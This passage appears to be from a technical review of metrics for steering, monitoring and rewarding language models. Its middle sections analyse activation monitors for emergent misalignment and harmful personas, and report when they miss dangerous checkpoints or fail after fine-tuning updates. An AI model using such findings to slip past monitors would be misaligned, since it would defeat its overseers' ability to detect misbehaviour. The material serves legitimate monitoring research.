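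| Average steering score, out of 2 | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting by the change in token confidence reportedly improves the steering score by 52.52% over selecting by the output score, but this appears to be a difference in percentage points. Relative to no selection, the output score raised the steering score by 74.87%, 70.43% and 80.03% in the three models, and the change in token confidence raised it by 146.28%, 132.89% and 103.73%. The average gap between the two methods is 52.52 points. Dividing the scores in the table gives relative improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. The output score was better in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and architecture, once by a wide margin (0.389 against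 0.143).

The gain over no selection is probably inflated too. Wang and colleagues formed several small sets of features from the two extremes, steered with each set and, for each SAE, kept the set with the best judge score. The best of several random sets would also beat the average feature, but they don't report that baseline. The selected features still steer poorly in absolute terms, since a mean of 0.399 implies that at least 60% of answers scored zero.

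The change in token confidence does surprisingly well for a metric that measures how strongly a feature affects the model but ignores what the feature is about. The output score also checks that the effect favours relevant tokens. Most SAE features may fail because their effects are too weak. Grades for following the instruction stayed between about 1.5 and 2 with and without selection, so the zeros probably come mainly from answers that never mention the concept. If so, finding any feature with a strong effect helps, and AxBench then tunes the strength to keep the text intact. The metric would be much less useful for choosing between features that all have strong effects.

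After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering score fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Someone who selects features by their effect would therefore gain no reliable advantage from also choosing the SAE with the best interpretability score.

### Correlation, gain recovered and trials saved

These studies validate their metrics in different ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose that steering at five layers scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and that the unsteered model scores 0.1. A metric that swaps the top two layers but ranks the rest correctly has a Spearman correlation of 0.9, but the layer it ranks first recovers only 0.3/0.8 = 38% of the available gain. A metric that ranks the best layer first and the other four in reverse order has a correlation of 0, but its top layer recovers all of the gain.

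The share of gain recovered is therefore a better test than correlation for a metric meant to produce a shortlist. Correlation suits granularity better, because Robertson and colleagues use granularity to estimate how difficult a concept will be rather than to choose a setting.

The number of trials saved is the measure closest to what a researcher cares about, but it depends on the search used for comparison. Against a full grid, the d′ shortlist of Hundia and colleagues saves 95 runs out of 110. The Parzen search of Robertson and colleagues needed only 13.7 trials on average to reach 95% of its best utility, without restricting the layers. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the concepts, models and scores differ, but they suggest that a good search algorithm can save about as many trials as using the geometry to choose layers. The two methods can also be combined, as the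 drop to 8.2 trials shows. A d′ shortlist has the practical advantage that the number of runs, here 15, is known in advance.

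## Internal signals that track judge scores during generation and training

Researchers can also monitor internal signals while a steered model generates text or while a model trains, to catch problems without sending every answer to a judge. Several of these signals rank settings or training checkpoints fairly well. Choosing a threshold for flagging problems is harder, because the right value depends on the judge, the model and the training method.

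### Why entropy alone is ambiguous

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of successful steering in the model's next-token probabilities. Their normalised branching factor (NBF) measures how many tokens the model is effectively choosing between. At each step t they take the entropy H of the distribution over the most probable tokens, exponentiate it, and average the result over the T tokens of the answer:

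NBF = (1/T) Σ exp(Hₜ)

If four tokens are equally probable, the branching factor at that step is 4. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the branching factor is 1.2.

Jafari and colleagues expect good steering to preserve or raise the NBF, since a collapse of probability onto a few tokens is a sign of failure. But entropy can also rise when steering spreads probability over irrelevant tokens. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, regardless of which tokens they belong to, so it cannot be used to distinguish this damage from a shift towards the concept.

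They therefore add a KL difference, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. Let q be the token distribution that comes from converting the steering vector alone into token probabilities. Let p and p̂ be the distributions from the activation before and after steering:

KL difference = D(p‖q) − D(p̂‖q)

The difference is positive when steering brings the model's distribution closer to the steering vector's. In this invented example, the vocabulary has four tokens and the concept is London.

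| Distribution | London | Thames | that | it | Branching factor | KL difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector alone (q) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | |
| Unsteered (p) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Steered towards the concept | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.77 | 1.54 |
| Flattened | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.77 | 0.43 |

The last two rows have the same branching factor, but the KL difference separates them. The flattened distribution still scores 0.43, although "London" and "Thames" are no more probable than before. This is because D(p‖q) subtracts the entropy of p, so any rise in entropy lowers the divergence. The KL difference is therefore informative only alongside the entropy.

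Jafari and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B towards Christianity in two ways. The NBF was almost identical throughout both answers, but the judge gave 0.22 out of 1 to the answer with a clear KL shift and 0.11 to the one without. They chose this pair to illustrate the contrast, so it doesn't show how often the KL difference helps.

### Predicting the judge's score

Jafari and colleagues' broader test used 30-token continuations of the prompt "I think". It covered nine concepts, two Gemma 2 models, two ways of building the steering vector, two ways of applying it and 16 strengths, which makes 1,152 conditions. They report 2,304 runs, twice as many, probably because two judges (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored every condition. The score to predict was the concept score multiplied by the coherence score.

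A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted judge scores from α and summary statistics of the NBF and KL signals, such as their mean and variance over the answer. On held-out conditions, it explained 47% of the variance (R²) in GPT-4o mini's scores and 54% in Gemini's, with root-mean-square errors of 0.073 and 0.116. Always guessing the average score would have given errors of about 0.100 and 0.172, calculated from R², so the forest reduced the error by roughly 27% and 33%.

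Some of that improvement may come from the steering strength, α. Judged quality tends to rise and then fall as α increases, so a forest given only α could predict part of the score. Jafari and colleagues don't report that baseline. They kept each experiment entirely in either the training or the test data, but they don't say that they held out whole concepts, so the forest might do worse on a new one. The regression also doesn't test their conclusion that the signals can predict success before the model has written the full text, because its features summarise all 30 tokens of each answer.

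The strongest single correlation came from attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens and sum to 1. The largest weight in the layer just after the intervention correlated at 0.71 and 0.72 with the two judges' coherence scores. Later layers showed no comparable correlation. These correlations appear to be computed across all steering strengths, so they may mostly reflect the difference between mild and destructive steering.

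### Judges that agree on order but not on level

Before the regression, Jafari and colleagues compared the two judges on 72 combinations of concept, model and steering method. Pearson's r was 0.84, but Krippendorff's α (unrelated to steering strength) was only 0.23. This statistic is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is low because Gemini gave much higher scores, averaging 0.40 against 0.22 for GPT-4o mini.

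Krippendorff's α rose to 0.85 after they z-scored the grades (subtracted each judge's mean and divided by that judge's standard deviation). With two judges, α on z-scored grades is almost identical to Pearson's r, so the 0.85 is not additional evidence of agreement. They also report an intraclass correlation of 0.78 as absolute agreement, but the value matches the formula for consistency, which ignores a constant offset between judges.

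The offset is harmless for ranking settings, but it matters for a monitor. An alarm at a predicted score of 0.3 would flag the average condition under GPT-4o mini but not under Gemini, so anyone who changes the judge has to reset the threshold.

### What an R² near 0.5 is good enough for

An R² of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between predicted and actual scores. If both are normally distributed, the predictions rank two randomly chosen conditions correctly 75% of the time. A researcher who discards the half with the lowest predictions keeps about 95% of the tenth with the highest actual scores. But the tenth with the highest predictions contains just under half of those conditions.

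So a predictor this accurate could halve the number of judge calls with little loss, but it shouldn't be used to choose the final setting. Using it to reduce judge calls is also less safe when all the settings are reasonable, since R² usually falls when the range of quality narrows.

Noise in the judges also limits how high R² can go. The two judges' scores correlate at 0.84, so one judge's scores explain about 71% of the variance in the other's. The forest's R² is 67% to 77% of what a second judge would achieve, although the 0.84 correlation was calculated on 72 combinations that are not the same sample as the regression's test data.

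### How cross-entropy grows with steering strength

A monitor for damage should also change predictably with the steering strength α. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how cross-entropy depends on α. Cross-entropy here is the average negative log-probability that the steered model assigns to tokens in ordinary text from a dataset. Louapre's surprise metric does the reverse, measuring how improbable steered answers are under the unsteered model. Cross-entropy on a dataset can be computed without generating answers, and its value at α = 0 is a natural baseline.

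The proof uses a simplified language model that has learned its training probabilities exactly. Each concept is a separate set of tokens. For a token z, let M(z) be its average log probability in contexts with the target concept minus its average log probability in contexts without it. Adding a difference-in-means vector then changes the token's probability to

p_α(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′))

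For small α, cross-entropy rises by approximately

ΔCE ≈ ½ α² Var(M)

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because the unsteered model already minimises cross-entropy, and near a minimum a small step in any direction has only a second-order effect.

Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and their values of M are 1 and −1, so the variance of M is 1. At α = 0.5, the quadratic approximation gives an increase of 0.125, close to the exact value of 0.120. At α = 2, it gives 2.0 while the exact value is 1.33, so the approximation is accurate only for mild steering.

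Real transformers add normalisation, which rescales activations before the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as α grows, the output comes to depend only on the steering vector and not on the prompt, so cross-entropy levels off. They measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text with eleven models and found both the U shape around zero and the plateau, where cross-entropy can't be used to distinguish a bad setting from a worse one.

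The theory predicts an S-shaped curve for the probability of the target concept, and answers judged by a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model mostly followed it. Exceptions included cases where the steered model produced mainly punctuation. The theory also predicts that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak, whose position depends on the context, and then falls. This context dependence agrees with Louapre's trials, in which a steering strength that worked for one prompt had no obvious effect on another.

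Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest excluding strengths at which the model clearly degenerates, then choosing the α that maximises the concept's presence without exceeding a cross-entropy budget. The quadratic rule makes the budget easy to apply. If α = 1 raises cross-entropy by 0.02, then α = 2 should raise it by about 0.08, and a budget of 0.10 would be reached near α = 2.2. They don't say how large the budget should be, and setting it would probably require judge scores. Cross-entropy also doesn't indicate whether steering works, since a vector for the wrong concept produces a U-shaped curve too.

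### Four measurements on one sweep

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) recorded four candidate monitors while increasing steering strength. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts that demanded dishonest or dismissive answers, then steered the models back towards honesty or compassion. GPT-OSS 120B scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

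They compared uniform steering, which adds the same vector at every token, with two selective methods, which change a token's activation only if its projection onto the steering direction falls below a boundary. The target method sets the projection to a fixed value, and the mirror method reflects it across the boundary.

| Measurement | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the steering direction | Rises with strength under uniform steering, stays far lower under the selective methods | Same pattern |
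| Size of the change to the activations | Rises under uniform steering, roughly constant under the selective methods | Same pattern |
| Cross-entropy of the answer | Lowest near the best strength, except for honesty with uniform steering | Rises under uniform steering; under the selective methods, stays near the dishonest baseline for honesty and falls with strength for compassion |
| Answer length | Jumps from about 360 to 1,000 tokens for compassion with strong uniform steering, stable for honesty | No jump |

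The projection predicts the judge's score poorly across steering methods. At the best strengths on Llama, honesty scored 75 with uniform steering and 77 with the target method, although the selective methods' projections were only about a third as large. For compassion, the scores were 78 and 75, although the projections differed by orders of magnitude. Steering changes the projection directly, so it partly measures the intervention.

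Cross-entropy as Herbster and colleagues compute it is more promising here. They measure surprise, as Louapre did, but first give the unsteered model a system prompt asking for the desired behaviour. Dishonest and broken answers are then both improbable, so the metric can have a minimum at honest, fluent answers. This requires a prompt that already elicits the target behaviour, which is available when steering is used to defend against a bad system prompt.

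However, the cross-entropy minimum did not reliably identify the best steering strength. For honesty with uniform steering on Qwen, the highest strength tested was best by the judge's scores, with 80 for honesty and 93 for coherence, but cross-entropy rose at higher strengths, so minimising it would have led to a weaker setting.

The length signal on Llama is easier to interpret. Answers had a limit of 1,024 tokens, so an average near 1,000 means that most answers probably hit the limit instead of ending normally. An alarm for long answers would catch this, but it would be little use on Qwen, whose normal compassionate answers were longer than its steered ones.

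Herbster and colleagues computed all of these metrics except length on the first 50 tokens, so that answers of different lengths were comparable. Checking only the opening of the first answer could miss damage that appears later. Over ten-turn conversations with uniform compassion steering on Llama, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18%.

### Persona vectors

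A projection can also be used to monitor a model without steering it. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts with only a description of a trait, such as "evil". The model answers questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it, and the persona vector is the difference in mean activations between the two groups of answers.

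To monitor an answer, a researcher averages its activations and computes the projection, which is the dot product of that average with the persona vector scaled to length 1. If the scaled vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the average activation is (5, 10), the projection is 3 + 8 = 11. If fine-tuning changes the average activation on the same prompts from (5, 5) to (5, 10), the projection rises from 7 to 11, so the model has moved 4 units towards the trait. The calculation adds almost no time, as Herbster and colleagues measured about 61 milliseconds per token on Llama both with and without a projection at every token.

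In *Neural Transparency* (2025), projections rose roughly linearly as system prompts specified higher levels of a trait, on a scale from 1 to 5. However, the experiment compared projections with the instructed level, not with the model's behaviour, which a monitor has to predict.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested a related direction against judged behaviour. They computed it by subtracting a model's average activation when playing many different roles from its average activation as the usual assistant. They then had Gemma, Qwen and Llama models play 275 roles, and followed each of 2,750 opening turns with 440 harmful requests. The opening turn's projection onto the direction correlated with the share of harmful answers on the next turn, with an absolute correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. Answers near the assistant end were rarely followed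 by harmful ones.

These correlations explain 15% to 27% of the variance in harm rates. They would be lower for single answers, because each harm rate averages 440 answers, which removes most of the noise. If harm rates had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a correlation of 0.5 with the rate would fall to 0.25 for individual yes-or-no verdicts. This fits the results of Hundia and colleagues, whose projections failed to classify single open-ended answers.

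Much of the correlation also probably comes from differences between prompts. In separate conversations, Lu and colleagues could predict 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection from the user's latest message alone. The projection measures how far the model has moved from its default character, rather than how far it has moved towards harm. In the role-play data, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

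Checking whether a projection works within one type of prompt also requires a judge that can rank similar answers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports how often people agreed with its judge on pairs of answers where the judge scored one below 20 and the other above 70. High agreement on such pairs would not show that the judge can rank answers it scores at 50 and 60.

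### Monitoring a model during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on narrow data, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. Judging enough answers to detect this at every checkpoint is expensive. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether projections can indicate when judging is necessary.

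One method starts by extracting directions for seven traits before training: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. At each checkpoint, it runs 115 neutral prompts through the model, averages the activations at the last input token and projects the average onto the seven directions. The model doesn't have to write any answers. A regression then uses the changes in the seven projections since the start of training to predict the share of misaligned answers, as judged by GPT-4o. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if that share exceeds 6%.

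The regression was fitted on four training datasets and tested on three others, with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The test covered 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. AUROC is the probability that a dangerous checkpoint gets a higher prediction than a safe one, counting ties as half.

| Monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
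| Seven traits, linear regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Persona vector for "evil", linear regression | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Main axis of change only, random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Training loss, random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The persona vector tracks emergent misalignment in new training runs, but at this threshold it flags a quarter of the safe checkpoints. The seven traits do far better than the persona vector with a random forest but no better with linear regression, so the improvement depends on combining them nonlinearly. Gradient boosting missed 2.3% of the dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of the safe ones. The random forest's 2.0% miss rate is the best of three results on the test data, so it may be slightly optimistic. The choice of traits also matters, since a random forest with seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

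In an experiment that comes close to testing the monitor within one type of prompt, Nghiem and colleagues trained the models on the same questions about extreme sports, once with dangerous answers and once with safe ones. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. In Llama, safe training moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous training did, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. Its predictions therefore depended on the content of the answers as well as on how far the activations moved.

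The alarm gave little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it came before misalignment crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. It is mainly useful for avoiding judge calls at checkpoints that are still safe.

### Thresholds, false alarms and model updates

A search only needs a metric that ranks settings correctly, but a monitor also needs a threshold, and AUROC does not measure whether the threshold is in the right place. In the table above, the persona vector and the main axis of change have the same AUROC, but one rarely misses danger and often raises false alarms, while the other does the reverse.

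The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how common the problem is. Almost half of the test checkpoints were dangerous. If only 100 of 10,000 were, the seven-trait forest would catch 98 of them and raise 198 false alarms, so a third of its alarms would be correct. The persona vector would catch 96 and raise about 2,500 false alarms, so fewer than 4% would be correct. The persona vector could still save judge calls, because three quarters of the checkpoints would not need judging, but each alarm would need to be checked before anyone acted on it.

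False alarms do more harm when they trigger a correction automatically. Herbster and colleagues used honest and dishonest answers to set the boundary for selective steering, and on Llama many tokens from ordinary questions also fell below it. The target method then moved activations that needed no correction, and accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU dropped from 82.2% to 65.8%. The mirror method scored 78.9% because it only slightly changes tokens just below the boundary. Including ordinary text when setting the boundary would have revealed the problem before deployment.

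A threshold can work well for correction but badly as an alarm. Lu and colleagues kept the projection from falling below a minimum, which cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing performance on their benchmarks. The best minimum was close to the normal assistant's average projection. An alarm set at that minimum would probably flag about half of all normal answers.

Thresholds also need to keep working when the model or training method changes. When Nghiem and colleagues switched from LoRA to full fine-tuning, AUROC stayed above 0.9, but the old threshold missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a new 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the random forest missed all of them, and refitting it on that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. When the model was already misaligned before training, even recalibration didn't restore reliable detection.

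*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that reducing the precision of a model's weights leaves most monitors intact, while fine-tuning methods such as LoRA often make them unreliable. The signal usually remains in the activations but no longer lines up with the monitor's direction. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates changed the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold but barely changed AUROC, so checking AUROC alone missed most of the failures. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This repair needs no judge, but it only controls false alarms. Measuring how many real problems the updated monitor misses still requires examples of bad behaviour with trusted labels.

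## Text similarity and likelihood as training rewards

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models using word overlap or token probabilities as the reward. In some cases, judged quality rose about as much as it did with a reward model, a large network trained on human preferences. This is surprising because a metric used as a reward, unlike one used only for monitoring, shapes the model. Any bad answers that score well are likely to become more common over hundreds or thousands of updates.

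Most of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, usually eight, and each answer gets a reward r. Its advantage A compares that reward with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. If four answers receive rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

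The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, because GRPO only differentiates the probabilities of the answers the model wrote. So a word count can be a reward even though it jumps whenever a token changes. The metric only needs to track judge scores within a group, because GRPO never compares answers to different prompts. Coarse judge scores are a handicap because the model learns nothing from a group in which all eight answers get the same grade. A metric with many possible values rarely produces ties, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies meaningless differences. For example, rewards of 0.199, 0.200, 0.200 and 0.201 produce the same advantages as the four rewards above.

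### How BLEU scores an answer

BLEU is a measure of word overlap that researchers in machine translation have used since 2002. It compares an answer with a reference answer:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so extra repetitions of a matching phrase don't raise pₙ. BP is the brevity penalty, which is 1 for an answer longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the answer. Suppose the reference is "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris".

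| Answer | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.76 |
| The Eiffel Tower is tall | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Paris has the Eiffel Tower | 4/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0/2 | 0.82 | 0 |

BLEU ranks the false answer first and gives the true paraphrase a score of zero. Software often smooths the counts so that one missing match doesn't reduce the whole score to zero, but the false answer still ranks first. With several references, BLEU gives credit for a sequence that occurs in any of them, so it tolerates paraphrase better.

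### Agreement between BLEU and people

Because of examples like these, many researchers consider BLEU unsuitable for open-ended text. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested it on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They had language models write the references and counted how often users preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

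| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Prefer the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5 0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

Chang and colleagues also give 75.6% for the larger reward model elsewhere in the paper, which would cut its lead over BLEU from 3.4 points to 1.4. The length rule is the fairest baseline for comparing the two. Using the figure in the table, the larger reward model improves on the length rule by 12.5 points. BLEU with five references improves on it by 9.1, nearly three quarters as much.

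A good reference has to resemble a good answer in length as well as content. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across reference models, BLEU tended to agree less with people when the difference in length was larger (a correlation of −0.78). It agreed with people least on maths and reasoning, where equivalent expressions can share few words.

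All of these comparisons are between answers to the same prompt, as GRPO requires. But they are probably easier than the comparisons in training, because the answers in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models, while a GRPO group contains eight attempts by one model.

### Training on BLEU

For training, Chang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts with reference answers from a public dataset. People wrote about 45% of the references, and language models wrote the rest. They ran each base model on the prompts and kept the 5,000 prompts whose answers had the lowest BLEU. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, training on the hardest prompts (those with the lowest BLEU) raised Qwen2.5 7B's average score on the test benchmarks from 34.3 to 45.3. Training on random prompts raised it to 40.7, and training on the easiest ones lowered it to 33.4.

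GRPO training then took one pass through the 5,000 prompts. Each update used four prompts with eight answers to each, which made 1,250 updates. For comparison, Chang and colleagues ran the same training with the smaller reward model supplying the reward, and again with random numbers as the reward. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the probability of the reference answers. The table gives the average over four benchmarks: MT-Bench, two versions of ArenaHard, and WildBench.

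| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

GPT-4.1 mini judged all four benchmarks, so the experiment directly tests whether optimising BLEU raises a judge's scores. Scores rose for all three models. The gain from BLEU was 89% of the gain from the reward model for the larger Qwen and 61% for the smaller one, and for Llama it was slightly larger than the gain from the reward model. Random rewards gave poor results, which rules out the possibility that GRPO improves these models whatever the reward.

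In the last row, fine-tuning on the same references for the same number of updates did better than BLEU in both Qwen models and about equally well in Llama. It also doesn't require the model to write eight answers per prompt. Chang and colleagues warn that no comparison is strictly fair, because the two methods optimise a model in fundamentally different ways. Still, fine-tuning seems the better method to try first when good references are available.

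BLEU had a clearer advantage in factual accuracy. The BLEU-trained Qwen 7B scored higher than the reward-model and fine-tuned versions on two of three datasets, and level with the reward-model version on the third, according to VeriScore, an automatic measure that extracts the claims in an answer and checks them against web searches. Matching a single reference did not noticeably harm creative writing, where the BLEU version scored 66.7 and the reward-model version 67.2.

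Two of the paper's co-authors also compared the BLEU and reward-model versions of Qwen 7B on 120 prompts without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so two equally good models would score above 50% if there were any ties. The second annotator may therefore have slightly preferred the reward-model version. The annotators agreed only moderately.

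Training also changed habits that BLEU barely measures. The smaller Qwen began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contain the word. One extra word hardly affects the overlap of a long answer, so the reward did little to discourage the habit. Training on the reward model led to a similar problem, with Qwen 3B opening 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!"

### What BLEU saves

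Scoring one answer took 0.8 milliseconds with the fastest BLEU software and 39 milliseconds with the smaller reward model. One training run scores 40,000 answers, which would take about half a minute with BLEU and 26 minutes with the reward model. This difference is small compared with the time it takes to generate the answers and update the model. The larger benefit of BLEU is that it doesn't require collecting human preferences, training a reward model, or keeping one in memory.

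The references also cost money. Claude's answers to the 50,000 prompts cost $237. Gemini's were free at the time but would have been a poor choice, because a model trained on 1,000 hard prompts with Gemini's references averaged only 34.6, against 42.4 with Claude's and 45.3 with the original references. Gemini's references averaged around 670 tokens, while training cut answers off at 512. The model often couldn't have matched the reference's length, and the brevity penalty would have pushed its answers as close to the limit as possible.

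Agreement with people only roughly predicted how well a set of references would work in training. Across five reference models, Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between the two, which they describe as moderately strong, but with only five data points it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### The probability of a reference answer

For questions with a short correct answer, a reward can use the reference without comparing texts. The model writes out its reasoning, the software replaces the model's final answer with the reference, and the reward is how probable the model finds the reference at that point. Good reasoning should make the right answer more probable. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, compute the reward as the mean of the reference's token probabilities:

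reward = (1/n) Σ pᵢ

Rewarding the mean of the token probabilities rather than their product makes a large difference. Suppose the reference has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products are 0.006 and 0.032, a fivefold difference due entirely to one improbable token, which may be improbable only because the model would have used a synonym. The means are nearly equal, at 0.54 and 0.55. When Yu and colleagues trained on the product, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from the untrained model's 41.4% to 33.5%. Training on the mean raised it to 55.4%.

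The mean can also be high despite an important error. If nine tokens of a ten-token reference are easy to guess, with probabilities of 0.95, lowering the probability of the decisive tenth token from 0.9 to 0.01 only lowers the mean from 0.95 to 0.86. Yu and colleagues partly deal with this by subtracting the reward the reference would get without reasoning, which removes the credit for easily guessed tokens. Leaving out this step lowered the TheoremQA result to 52.7%.

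One test compared the probability reward with people's verdicts on eight answers to each of 100 questions, half of them maths. On general questions, a program with fixed rules for matching answers had an AUROC of 0.61, because it often rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. A language model trained to verify answers reached 0.69, and the probability reward did at least 20% better than that model. On maths, the fixed rules already reached 0.95, so the probability reward had little room to improve on them.

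The differences after training were smaller. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 40.9% over seven benchmarks before training, and afterwards 53.6% with the probability reward, 52.6% with the fixed rules and 52.0% with the trained verifier. The fixed rules had an AUROC not far above chance on general questions, but they produced a model almost as good as the one trained with the much more accurate probability reward. Here too, a metric's accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide to how much training on it would help.

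Long answers are harder to train with these rewards. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 comparison in Qwen and Llama models, found that the rewards all worked about equally well on questions with checkable answers, and slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. On long-form answers, training on the log probability of the reference answer only matched supervised fine-tuning, and it reduced the model's reasoning to almost nothing. Supervised fine-tuning also raises the log probability of the reference, so the two methods are equivalent when there is no reasoning. Even when the model keeps reasoning, a single reward for the whole response gives little indication of which steps helped. *GeneralThinker* (2026) tries to correct this by rewarding individual tokens.

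### Inferring the instruction from the answer

When there is no reference answer, the instruction can take its place. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) give a small language model only the answer and ask it to infer the instruction that most plausibly produced it. The reward is the similarity between the inferred instruction and the real one. The method, called FLIP, assumes an answer that drifts off topic will suggest a different instruction.

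The similarity measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the inferred instruction's words that occur in the real one, and recall is the share of the real instruction's words that occur in the inferred one. Suppose the real instruction is "List three causes of the French Revolution" and the inferred one is "Give an overview of the French Revolution, focusing on its causes". Excluding articles, the real instruction has six words, the inferred one has nine, and they share four. Precision is therefore 4/9, recall is 4/6, and F1 is 0.53.

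FLIP doesn't need a judge, but it saves little compute because every answer still takes a model call. Its advantage is that a small model may be better at the task FLIP gives it than at grading. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models of up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2, which asks models to pick the best of four answers, so guessing is right 25% of the time. FLIP averaged 34.5%. The same models averaged 17.3% when they rated each answer, 19.7% when they compared pairs and 21.0% when they ranked all four.

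These judges did worse than guessing because the test counts ties and unreadable verdicts as errors. F1 has many more possible values than a grade from 1 to 10, so part of FLIP's lead probably comes from having fewer ties, as with expected grades. The results also vary greatly by subject, and show that FLIP mostly detects irrelevant answers. On the subset that tests whether answers stay on topic, FLIP scored 59.6% and the best judging method 27.3%. On factual accuracy, precise instructions and maths, FLIP scored 27.9%, 23.3% and 27.2%, which is close to guessing. With models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, comparing pairs scored 36.1% on maths, against 26.3% for FLIP.

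FLIP was still useful in training. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with GRPO on 12,000 real user prompts and tested it on five benchmarks of reasoning, maths and instruction following. The average score rose from 62.3 to 64.6 with FLIP and to 63.5 with a judge when both used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average was 64.9 with FLIP and 64.1 with the judge. A program can check most of the answers or constraints in these benchmarks, so the gains don't simply reflect an LLM judge's preferences. But FLIP's lead over the judge is only about one point and could easily change with a different training seed.

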